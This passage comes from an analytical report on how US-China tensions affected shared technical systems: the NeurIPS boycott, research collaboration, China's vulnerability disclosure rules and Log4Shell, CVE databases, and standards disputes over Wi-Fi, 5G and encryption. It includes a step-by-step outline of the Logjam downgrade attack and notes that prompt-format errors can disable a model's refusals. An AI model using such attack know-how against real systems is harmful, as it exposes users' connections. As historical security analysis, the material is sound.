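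The CCF responded on 25 March by calling on all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to review for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientific societies, stopped funding scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. It redirected the money to domestic conferences, or to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars", according to its *Statement* (2026). Scientists applying for CAST projects could no longer list NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements, although Chinese societies could still evaluate the papers and give them credit.

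The organisers backed down the same day. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, and said the linked tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. It added that its corrected policy matched those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The "Institutional Eligibility" section of the revised handbook from NeurIPS (2026) only refers authors to the US State Department's guidelines. An engineer at a listed company still has to interpret them or ask the employer's lawyer, who has the same reasons to be cautious as the conference's lawyers.

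The apology did not end the boycott. Three weeks later, The Wire China reported that CAST had kept its position and that some researchers were still refusing to oversee reviews. A scientist who had supervised reviewers as an area chair said many colleagues would not submit papers because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

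Within four days, a mistaken American rule had led to a Chinese one, which stayed in place after the American rule ended. By April, these academics were weighing what their own institutions and funders would think, and American sanctions were no longer keeping them away.

It is less clear how many authors stayed away. Contacts did not collapse. The committee listed by NeurIPS includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a chair of the evaluations and datasets track from Ant Group, a Chinese company affiliated with Alibaba. Tie-Yan Liu, the founding president of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, is also scheduled to give an invited talk in Sydney in December. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), no scholar working at a mainland Chinese university or institute had ever given one at the main venue. But an invitation to one prominent scientist is weak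 evidence about the thousands of authors who had to decide by the May deadline whether to submit.

Submissions to another conference hint at how far official disapproval changes those choices. The CCF had lowered the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) from an A grade to a B, and Chinese universities use these grades in promotions. China still supplied more than 4,000 submissions in 2026, over 60% of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Leiphone concludes that people may overestimate the influence of the CCF's grades. This is plausible but unproven, since the article gives neither the date of the downgrade nor the number of Chinese submissions the year before. A B grade is also a milder signal than a public call for a boycott.

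The same conference, held in the German city of Bremen in August, shows that even without sanctions, researchers can have papers accepted but be unable to attend. It accepted 541 Chinese papers, and 669 people from China registered, the most of any country. Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer than that in the halls. Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said many had stayed home because some visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou refused large numbers of applicants.

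### Whether Americans and Chinese still write papers together

Research collaboration between the United States and China has weakened over years, whereas the episodes at IEEE and NeurIPS lasted days. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years, told The Wire China that US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The share of papers with authors from both countries has since fallen, and research networks are clustering around either China or the United States.

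Because Chinese science has grown so fast, the share of papers written jointly can fall even while collaboration increases. The ACM published about 40,000 articles in 2025, and 40% had a corresponding author in China, double the 2020 level. Among the 50 institutions that contributed most to the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the total, according to the South China Morning Post. Suppose authors from both countries write 10,000 of 100,000 papers together in one year, and 12,000 of 200,000 some years later. The number of joint papers rises by 2,000, but their share falls from 10% to 6%.

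The timing does not show the cause either. The United States added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, a few months after starting the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. China closed its borders in 2020 because of the pandemic, and visa restrictions tightened over the same period. Any of these could have reduced the number of joint papers, and their effects cannot be separated using Zhang's figures alone.

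*The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang, 2024) tracked more than 113,000 US-based scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compared those who had worked with people in China with those who had worked with people in other foreign countries. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, began investigating scientists for undisclosed foreign ties. Scientists with Chinese collaborators then became less productive relative to the others, especially when the measure accounted for their papers' influence.

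This design removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in laboratories during the pandemic, but it cannot fully remove causes specific to China, such as its unusually long border closure. The study covers the life sciences, where one agency funds much of the work and can threaten a career directly. AI researchers depend less on that agency, and many work for companies, so the effect may differ in size for them, though the mechanism probably still applies. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who was communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, sees very few US-China collaborations now and says people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

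Some of the lost collaboration may have moved to Europe. MERICS found that joint AI research between Europe and China was growing, with Britain, Germany and France among China's leading partners. Chinese co-authors more often initiated the work, and the Chinese government funded 60% of the papers that disclosed their funding. European laboratories could therefore pass methods and findings between the United States and China, as long as their own governments allow it.

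### What carries over to open-weight models

Public files survived all these disputes, and model weights should survive even better than code. A Linux driver needs constant maintenance because the kernel keeps changing, but a saved copy of Qwen will still work in five years if the tester also keeps the software that runs it.

A tester working from a saved copy of a model would not get the developer's corrections. The copy and its model card would keep whatever faults they had when downloaded, just as a project that GitHub has made a read-only archive keeps any flaw found later. People abroad could retrain the model to fix a weakness, but without the developer's data and knowledge they would be less likely to notice what else the fix had changed.

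Hosted models resemble the services that GitHub cut off. GitHub restored code hosting to Iran under a 2021 licence, but it still lists Iran, Russia and Belarus among the places where nobody may sell or export Copilot, its AI coding assistant, without authorisation. A programmer in Tehran can therefore download open-weight models from public repositories on GitHub but has no authorised access to Copilot.

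Programs that run open-weight models, convert them between formats or score them on benchmarks could lose maintainers as Linux did, because they are ordinary open-source projects with volunteers in many countries. The weights themselves have no close parallel, since one company usually trains a model and outsiders do not maintain it. If one of these software projects dropped its Chinese maintainers, Chinese models might still run on it, but errors in how it handled them would take longer to find. A small error, such as the wrong marker at the start of a prompt, can lower a model's score or stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and a tester could easily mistake the error for a fault in the model.

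Lost trust matters more for safety work than for ordinary downloading, because much safety work happens before anything becomes public. Testers share unpublished attacks, ask developers whether strange results are real, and review one another's methods. IEEE's lawyers worried about this kind of private exchange. A researcher who has seen two venues exclude Chinese companies by mistake may avoid such exchanges even when the law allows them.

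Conferences also attach conditions to publication, and these do not transfer when a file is shared across a border. In its handbook, NeurIPS asks authors to document their models and data with structured templates, to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures if they expose a security flaw. The organisers can reject a paper that breaks the code of ethics and inform the author's institution. The same rules apply to researchers from Stanford and Tsinghua, but only if they submit to the conference.

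If a Chinese team takes a new safety benchmark to a domestic conference instead of an international one, the benchmark might not be reviewed by anyone who has tested American models. The team would then miss the objections that such reviewers tend to raise. This could happen even if the domestic conference had equally strict rules and foreign developers could download the benchmark the same day.

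## What national rules did to vulnerability disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. People who find one usually tell the software's maker privately, so the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. For decades people followed this custom voluntarily across borders. In 2021 China made parts of it law and gave its government early access to many of the reports. Foreigners could still download the same software, but the rules changed who hears about a flaw and when. AI testers depend on similar private reports.

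### From a private report to a public number

Suppose a researcher in Chengdu finds that a router made by a Dutch company accepts any password longer than 200 characters. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher emails the company instructions for reproducing the fault. They then agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody who knows about the flaw may reveal it. CNCF TAG Security's *Embargo Policy*, a template for open-source projects, forbids people even to hint at a flaw under embargo, and anyone who reveals information, even by accident, must report what they revealed and to whom.

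The company writes a fix, sends it to customers, and then publishes the flaw under a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that a hospital in Brazil and a security firm in Japan know they are discussing the same flaw. The American non-profit MITRE runs the list with US government money. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study of China's disclosure system published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that nearly 300 organisations could issue CVE numbers in 2023. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds each new entry automatically. No American law requires researchers or companies to submit flaws to the list.

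If a company does nothing about a reported vulnerability, the researcher can threaten to publish it. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, and have little other leverage over a slow company.

| Step | Ordinary practice | What a national rule can change |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder tells the maker | Forbid telling foreigners, or require a copy for the state |
| Embargo | Only people working on the fix know | Add a government agency to those who know |
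| Fix | The maker repairs the product and warns customers | Set a deadline or penalties |
| Publication | Finder and maker publish after the fix or a deadline | Delay or forbid publication |
| Public number | The flaw gets a CVE entry | Create a separate national list |

### China's 2021 rules

In June 2019, China's industry ministry published draft rules for managing cybersecurity vulnerabilities, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019). In DigitalEurope's *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation* (2019), trade associations asked the ministry to follow ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for disclosure. The ministry issued the final rules jointly with the police ministry and the internet regulator, and they took effect on 1 September 2021. They were still in force in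 2026, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), the companies that make hardware and software have the heaviest duties. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must verify and fix it, and must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The report must give the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and reach, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the company must also tell that supplier. Companies that cause serious harm or refuse to correct a breach face fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

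Researchers have no such duty to report to the state. The rules encourage them to send flaws to the ministry and three other state databases, and a separate article encourages them to tell the product's maker (HackerOne's translation, *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Several foreign accounts missed this difference. Schneier wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) also includes researchers among those who must report. The difference often matters little in practice, because a company that follows the rules will tell the ministry within two days of hearing from a researcher.

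The limits on publication do bind researchers, who may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. Anyone who thinks earlier publication is necessary must "conduct a joint assessment" with the maker and inform the industry and police ministries, which then take charge of publication. During major national events, nobody may publish a flaw "without the approval of the Ministry of Public Security". The rules also forbid exaggerating a flaw's danger or publishing tools built to exploit it.

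Careful researchers already followed some of these practices, but the rules weaken the threat to publish. If a company ignores a researcher's reports, the researcher can no longer simply set a date for publishing them.

The limit on foreign contact has one exception. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* translates Article 9(7) as barring researchers from giving undisclosed details to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers". On that wording, the researcher in Chengdu may still email the Dutch router company, but may not warn a foreign security firm whose customers use the router, or ask a colleague at a Dutch university to check the finding. If 40 manufacturers had copied the same faulty code, the researcher would have to contact each one instead of giving the details to a foreign coordination centre.

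China had defensive reasons for the rules. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* notes that the rules emphasise preventing attacks on Chinese networks, and that the drafters almost certainly had foreign espionage in mind. A ministry that hears about a flaw early can warn Chinese power stations and banks. The two-day rule does not stop it from also passing the flaw to Chinese hackers.

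### Log4Shell and Alibaba's late report

The first big test of the rules came within three months, with a flaw known as Log4Shell in Log4j, a free component that records what happens inside other programs. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, and thousands of software packages include it. A feature added in 2013 let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a line of specially written text.

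On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher on Alibaba Cloud's security team, emailed Apache a description of the flaw, its place in the code and a working demonstration. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US government panel, reconstructs the next three weeks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | Alibaba's engineer reports the flaw to Apache |
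| 29 November | Apache begins reviewing a fix, in public |
| 6 December | Apache posts a trial version of the fix, without a security warning |
| 9 December | BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posts a partly hidden screenshot of an attack on WeChat; Alibaba's engineer alerts Apache |
| 10 December | Apache releases the fixed version and the CVE entry becomes public |
| 13 December | Alibaba tells the industry ministry, according to the Chinese government |

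Apache had thought an embargo impractical because so many organisations used Log4j. Its volunteers also work in public, so anyone can read a proposed fix and deduce the flaw. The board suspected that someone at or near BoundaryX had deduced it from the trial version, but could not confirm this. Within five days of the WeChat post, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks.

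Alibaba called the ministry 19 days after it emailed Apache. The ministry had learned of the flaw only on 9 December, according to CPO Magazine. Later that month it suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats, according to Chinese press reports relayed by The Hacker News (2021). The suspension was for six months, after which the ministry would review what the company had done to improve, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw*.

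Alibaba may not have broken the rules, because Log4j belongs to Apache and the two-day deadline covers a company's own products. The Cyber Safety Review Board reasoned that Alibaba had to report the flaw because its own products contained Log4j, which would make its report 17 days late. If the Board is right, large Chinese technology companies must report most of the serious flaws they find in popular open-source code, since they usually use the code themselves.

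The Chinese government has not publicly explained the penalty. In July 2022 an official at its Washington embassy read the board a ministry statement that called Alibaba's discovery of the flaw and report to Apache "worthy of recognition", but the official would not take further questions. The ministry may have objected only to the delay. Even so, a Chinese engineer who followed the case would have learned that telling a foreign maker first can get an employer into trouble. The board feared that the case would deter other researchers, and its chair, Robert Silvers, publicly praised the Alibaba engineer, as CBS News reported.

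If Alibaba had met the deadline, the ministry would have known about Log4Shell on 26 November, two weeks before the fixed version came out. The ministry could have used that time to protect Chinese networks or to attack foreign ones. The board, which also examined classified American information, found no evidence that Chinese or other attackers used the flaw before 9 December. One company saw activity at the start of December, but thought it looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration.

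### Where the ministry's copies go

Cary and Del Rosso used membership lists, procurement papers and the databases' instructions to trace what happens to a vulnerability report after it reaches the ministry. The ministry's database opened on the day the rules took effect. It publishes nothing. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

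The rules require the ministry to share reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a second database, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), and gives its partners access. These partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency; Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem; and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence.

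The intelligence ministry also has its own database, the CNNVD, and companies that want to be official partners must submit flaws to it. A top-tier partner has to employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the quotas for all 151 partner companies and found that the agreements require at least 1,955 flaws a year. Nobody outside the system has counted how many the partners actually submit.

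For a foreign company, the rules mainly change who learns of a flaw first. Cary and Del Rosso cite nine days as the usual gap between a report and a fix in 2018 and 2019. If a company tells the ministry about a flaw on day two and releases its fix on day nine, the ministry knows a week before customers can protect themselves. Everyone else still hears on day nine, so counting the days from report to fix would not reveal the change.

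It is harder to establish whether Chinese hackers use these reports. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with hacking duties "would be negligent" to ignore such a source. They also cite Microsoft, which saw Chinese groups carry out more attacks using previously unknown flaws in the first year of the rules and considered the rules a likely cause. They concede that Microsoft's observation covered less than a year of data.

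Chinese hackers also have other sources of software flaws. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chat messages in which employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed a request to the police ministry for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a domestic hacking contest. An increase in attacks could come from flaws found at the contest, supplied by the intelligence ministry's partners or discovered by the hackers themselves. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* treats the rules as one part of a system that also includes contests, incentives and private contractors.

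More direct evidence comes from earlier statistics on the CNNVD, the intelligence ministry's database, which depends on voluntary reports. In 2017 Recorded Future, an American security company, found that the CNNVD published the most dangerous flaws late, in a pattern that suggested the ministry was keeping them for its hackers. The CNNVD's monthly reports stop in November 2017, the month Recorded Future published this finding, and the ministry then wiped the historical data from the website. Chinese intelligence was therefore probably using flaw reports for attacks before 2021, and the new rules gave it access to flaws that companies had previously kept to themselves.

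The United States wants undisclosed flaws too. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) asks whether the country has the supply chain to support more offensive hacking. But American agencies have to find flaws, buy them, or spot them in use, because no law requires companies to hand them over.

The Chinese database may also help defenders. If Chinese security firms can read every report in it, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can start blocking attacks before a fix exists. American security firms usually learn of a flaw only when it gets a CVE number or when someone attacks one of their customers.

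### Whether foreign companies now hear less from China

Chinese researchers used to report a large share of the world's security flaws, so a drop in their reports would leave many products less safe. Some evidence suggests that their reporting has fallen, but part of the decline began before China's 2021 disclosure rules.

In 2017 the police ministry stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been winning hundreds of thousands of dollars for finding flaws that product makers then fixed. Beijing Chaitin, a security company, said it would submit flaws to the intelligence ministry's database instead. The United States later put several Chinese security companies on its Entity List. *Dragon Tails*, a 2022 Atlantic Council study that Cary and Del Rosso summarise, found that those companies reported significantly fewer flaws afterwards, so the American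 restriction also reduced the warnings that makers received.

Cary and Del Rosso describe one company's experience after September 2021. The company, a foreign maker of industrial equipment, obeyed the rules and told the ministry about flaws it found in its own products. The ministry sent it no reports of flaws that others had found in those products, and the company received significantly fewer reports from China than before.

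Cary and Del Rosso's other evidence comes from CNVD's section on industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. The section published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. They reason that if the ministry had passed flaws on to the systems' makers, the makers would have fixed them and CNVD would then have published them. They conclude that the ministry is probably not telling these makers about the flaws.

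This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same numbers. The ministry opened its own database for industrial flaws in 2021, and researchers may have stopped sending reports to the older, voluntary one. They may also still email makers directly, which would not require going through CNVD. A few dozen people moving to secret work could also reduce the count without any change in the law, since, according to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*, China relies on a relatively small number of elite hackers to find important flaws.

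CNVD's weekly bulletins suggest that the overall decline was gradual, though four weeks of data are far too few to establish a trend. The database collected 588 flaws in the week of 20 December 2021 and 595 in the week of 10 January 2022, four months after the rules took effect. It collected 260 in a week of January 2025 and 363 in a week of May 2025. In both 2025 weeks, about three quarters of the entries were zero-days, flaws for which no fix was yet available, compared with a third in the December 2021 week. That fits poorly with Cary and Del Rosso's suggestion that CNVD discloses less because it now waits for fixes, unless it is collecting flaws that it does not publish.

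A better test would use the acknowledgements that Microsoft, Apple and others publish when they fix a flaw, which usually name the finder. It would count the Chinese finders named each quarter from 2016 to 2024, with companies on the Entity List counted separately, and check whether the numbers fell after the travel ban, the listings or September 2021. For now, the fall in reports from the listed companies is well supported, but the effect of the Chinese rules on reports to foreign makers is only a reasonable guess.

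### Microsoft's early warnings

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft has long given security companies in many countries advance details of flaws it is about to fix. A member company can then write a rule to detect attacks and have it running on customers' machines on the day the flaw becomes public. Chinese companies belonged to the program too.

In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups, an accusation Beijing denied, and investigated whether the programme had leaked. In August it confirmed that it had cut back what some members receive. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer get sample attack code in advance, but would get a written description when the fix came out.

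The two-day duty covers a company's own products, so it probably never required a Chinese security firm to hand over Microsoft's advance details. Microsoft still chose which members to restrict based on their country's laws. A Chinese security firm that has never leaked anything now gets less help, as does a Wuhan hospital that runs SharePoint and relies on that firm. AI developers could respond the same way if they became unsure where their private findings end up.

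Microsoft's line could exclude more countries over time. When the Chinese rules came out, Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws, told The Record that the biggest problem would come if other countries imposed the same requirement. Each government would then hold a store of unfixed flaws that foreign spies would want to steal. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers to report flaws to the authorities within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting them.

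A government can also help with disclosure without compelling anyone. Japan's official scheme is based on an economy ministry notice that recommends how people should handle flaw reports. The scheme received 19,859 reports between July 2004 and December 2025, more than 900 a year, according to a 2026 study group report from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency.

### Several databases, one numbering system

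The US government pays for the CVE list, which is used worldwide. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the list would expire the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Without the extension, many copies of existing entries would have remained available, but new flaws might have gone without numbers. Security teams would then have had to work out from descriptions whether two warnings concerned the same flaw.

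Europe already had alternatives under way. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025, as an earlier EU law required. Its entries have European numbers but also give the CVE number when there is one. A computer emergency centre in Luxembourg started GCVE, a system in which different organisations can issue numbers without a central authority. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59775* (2025) reproduces the CVE list's record of a flaw in Apache's web server under the number GCVE-0-2025-59775, so anyone who knows the CVE number can work out the GCVE number.

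These European databases are mostly a backup, since they copy the common record and keep its numbers. They would begin to fragment it if they numbered many flaws missing from the CVE list, or if two lists numbered the same flaw separately and nobody matched the entries. A hospital's scanning software might then report one flaw as two, or miss one listed only in a database it did not check.

China's databases do less to back up the common record. The intelligence ministry's CNNVD publishes more entries every year, but Cary and Del Rosso could trace each one to information already public elsewhere. It could serve as a copy if the CVE list disappeared, as long as the ministry did not withhold entries. CNVD used to add entries of its own but now publishes fewer. The industry ministry's database numbers flaws using a scheme that appears to match no public one, so a foreign company that obtained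 a list of those numbers could not tell which of its products they referred to.

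## What happened to technical standards when countries diverged

A technical standard is a document that sets shared rules for making or testing a product. The ISO standard for paper sizes, for example, lets a Brazilian printer take Finnish paper. Wi-Fi standards specify how a laptop and an access point identify each other and encrypt what they send. Other standards specify how a laboratory should test a product, and an agreed method for testing AI models would be a standard of this kind.

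A government may want its own version of a technical standard because the common one has a security hole, because it fears foreign spies, or because it wants to give domestic companies an advantage. Often it has several of these motives at once, and outsiders can rarely tell which matters most. Disputes over Wi-Fi, 5G and encryption show when countries returned to a common standard and when they had little reason to.

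### How ISO adopts a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is made up of national standards bodies. Dunkelman's *Adventures in Cryptographic Standardization* explains that experts in ISO's encryption group meet every six months to discuss proposals, but the countries make the decisions, with one vote each. After a proposal's initial study period, the experts revise a working draft until they think it is ready, and then the national bodies vote on it.

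ISO aims for consensus, meaning that no important party still has a serious objection. In doubtful cases, two thirds of the votes cast can be enough. Many national bodies have no specialist in the subject and either abstain or approve by default, so a few countries with good experts can decide the outcome.

ISO cannot make anyone use its standards, but World Trade Organization rules favour international standards. A country that requires importers to meet an ISO standard is therefore harder to challenge than one that requires them to meet its own. Slides published by IACR, the international association of cryptology researchers, list this trade benefit among the reasons for going to ISO.

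### China's Wi-Fi standard

The first encryption method for Wi-Fi had serious flaws. In May 2003 China issued a replacement called WAPI and made it compulsory from 1 December, according to *WAPI* (Rollins, 2004), a case study by an American industry group. Meanwhile IEEE, which writes the main Wi-Fi standards, was working on its own repair, 802.11i.

WAPI did not work with IEEE's security method, and China kept its encryption algorithm secret. Only a few Chinese companies received it. Mark's *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* (2004) put the number at "a half dozen or so", and Ellinger put it at 11 in a 2006 talk at Stanford. A foreign company that wanted to sell wireless equipment in China had to partner with one of them, possibly a competitor. Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) reported that China had a real security problem to fix, but also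 wanted to rely less on foreign technology and give its companies an edge.

China's WAPI mandate never took full effect. In November 2003 the Chinese government delayed it until June 2004, then shelved it after Washington objected. China then took WAPI to ISO, where it competed with 802.11i. At a meeting in Frankfurt in February 2005, the Chinese delegation walked out, accusing IEEE of breaking ISO's rules, according to Government Technology. ISO eventually put both proposals to a fast-track ballot in which members could approve both, either or neither.

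In voting that ended in March 2006, 86% of members supported 802.11i and 22% supported WAPI. InformationWeek reported that many voters were concerned about WAPI's lack of openness. WAPI's promoters accused their rivals of "dirty tricks", and in June China walked out of the meeting ISO had called to hear its appeal, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

China had published WAPI's encryption algorithm in January 2006, but that left foreign experts only two months to study it before the ballot closed. China submitted WAPI again in October 2009. This time, a majority voted in favour in the January 2010 ballot, according to the Linux Wireless wiki. The American and British standards bodies still objected, because IEEE kept updating Wi-Fi and a security method written separately might not keep up with the changes. China withdrew the proposal, and ISO closed the project in November 2011.

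Publication had dealt with the secrecy, but two groups still maintained parts of one technology. That is a serious problem for Wi-Fi, because a traveller wants one laptop to connect in both Shanghai and Paris, and its maker wants to build only one version. This need for products to work together, called interoperability, gave foreign manufacturers a strong reason to fight the mandate and made it costly for China to enforce. The American government's intervention added to the pressure.

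### Huawei and the silent engineers

In 2019 telecoms companies were writing the standards for 5G mobile networks, and Huawei was one of the main contributors. On 16 May the US Commerce Department added Huawei to a blacklist called the Entity List, which also led IEEE to exclude Huawei's reviewers for a short time. The companies still wanted a common standard, but the listing made it risky for some of them to discuss it.

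*Some big tech firms cut employees' access to Huawei, muddying 5G rollout* (Dave and Prentice, 2019) reported that by 10 June 2019, Intel, Qualcomm, the research company InterDigital and the South Korean carrier LG Uplus had told staff to stop informal technical talks with Huawei. Engineers normally have many such talks at standards meetings, and can use them to find out why a rival objects to a proposal and what change would satisfy it.

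The department had already tried to prevent this. On 22 May it issued a temporary licence that allowed work on 5G standards with Huawei, but a later version dropped that permission, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Revises Export Controls on Huawei* (2020). Some standards bodies planned to leave the United States or limit American participation. Officials and industry sources said in a 2020 Reuters report, carried by the South China Morning Post, that American engineers kept quiet in meetings while Huawei gained influence. Much of this evidence comes from people who wanted the rule changed. A count of American proposals at 5G meetings before and after May 2019 would be stronger evidence.

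The department published three versions of an exemption for standards work:

| Version | Who could be in the room | What Americans could share | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Technology under the lightest export controls | Sharing had to help develop or revise a voluntary standard in a consensus-based organisation |
| September 2022 | Any organisation put on the Entity List under its main provision | The same, plus lightly controlled software and some encryption technology | Members had to intend to publish the standard, and compliance with it had to be voluntary |
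| July 2024 | Anyone covered by the export rules' restrictions on particular users and uses | The same as in 2022 | The standard is already public, or members intend to publish it |

The June 2020 version of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), covered only Huawei and its affiliates. An American engineer could discuss a lightly controlled antenna design with Huawei, but had to stop if someone from another company on the Entity List joined the meeting. Standards bodies often don't record where participants work, so the engineer might not know that this had happened. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) told the Commerce Department that the Entity List had particularly affected the association's members because so many of them work on standards.

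Gesmer Updegrove, a law firm that advises standards bodies, was pleased with the 2022 version of the exemption, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List* (2022). The firm said the department had provided "virtually everything" it had asked for and that most bodies could now admit any company on the Entity List. Others were less satisfied because the exemption did not override other restrictions, such as those on military users. Since June 2020 the department had also listed more than 400 organisations under provisions the exemption did not cover. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting a listed organisation might attend.

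In July 2024 the department stopped specifying who could be present and instead exempted work that meets the conditions in the table from the export rules. The exemption now also covers work done after a standard is published, including testing whether products follow it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* cites air safety as a reason for the change, since American and Russian officials both work on standards at the International Civil Aviation Organization. It concludes that the danger of losing influence over standards "far outweighs" the risk of sharing basic technology with listed companies.

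In comments on the earlier rule, one organisation complained that it was losing time-sensitive information about cyberattacks and security flaws because the exemption did not cover discussion of them. Another warned that excluded companies might develop competing standards and keep the flaws they found to themselves. The second comment is a prediction, but it fits the evidence that Chinese security companies on the Entity List reported fewer flaws to foreign makers.

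After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List, American companies had to wait more than five years for a rule that let them attend standards meetings without checking whether other participants were on the list. The mobile industry could withstand the delay because 5G phones and networks must work together, which gave companies a commercial reason to keep a single standard.

### Weak encryption for foreigners

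Interoperability can also spread a bad national rule to everyone. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies made weaker versions for foreign customers. American websites that wanted to serve those customers had to support both versions. The designers of SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that protect web connections, included the weak methods. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) shows that they were still in TLS 1.0 in 1999.

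The United States relaxed its limits on exporting strong encryption around 2000, but many servers still supported the weak methods designed to comply with them. Hardly anyone noticed, since modern browsers normally used strong encryption. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could force modern browsers and servers to use the weak methods.

Logjam targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which a browser and a server agree on a secret by exchanging numbers calculated from a large prime. The attacker sits between them, perhaps by controlling a café's Wi-Fi, and does the following:

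1. The browser asks the server for strong encryption. The attacker replaces this with a request for the export version.
2. The server replies with a prime of only 512 bits, about 155 decimal digits.
3. The attacker passes on the reply in a form that makes the browser think it has received an ordinary strong option.
4. The attacker calculates the secret from the exchanged numbers, then reads or changes the traffic.

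The calculation in the last step would normally take too long, but most of it depends only on the prime, and many servers used the same one. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) spent a week doing that part for one shared prime, and could then break each connection in about a minute. Their paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, reports that 82% of vulnerable servers used a single prime, which exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular sites with encrypted connections. This suggests that about 8.5% of these sites were vulnerable in all (7% divided by 82%).

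Bassill (2015) explains that FREAK, published in March 2015, did much the same to RSA, another way of setting up a secret. It relied on browsers that accepted a weak RSA key they had not asked for. Browser makers responded to Logjam by rejecting short primes.

The export rule was meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but by then it had also been putting Americans at risk for years, even those using up-to-date browsers to visit American sites. The danger came from servers that still supported the weak version for compatibility long after anyone needed it, so two fully separate systems would not have had this problem.

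### The NSA's ciphers at ISO

In 2013 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published Simon and Speck, two families of encryption algorithms for devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to ISO in 2014. NIST had encouraged the NSA to submit them to outside scrutiny.

The NSA had a poor reputation by then. It had promoted Dual EC, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs, and ISO had adopted it in 2005. Two researchers showed in 2007 that it could contain a back door, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion. *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (Schneier, 2017) quotes one of the leaked budget documents, which requested money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems".

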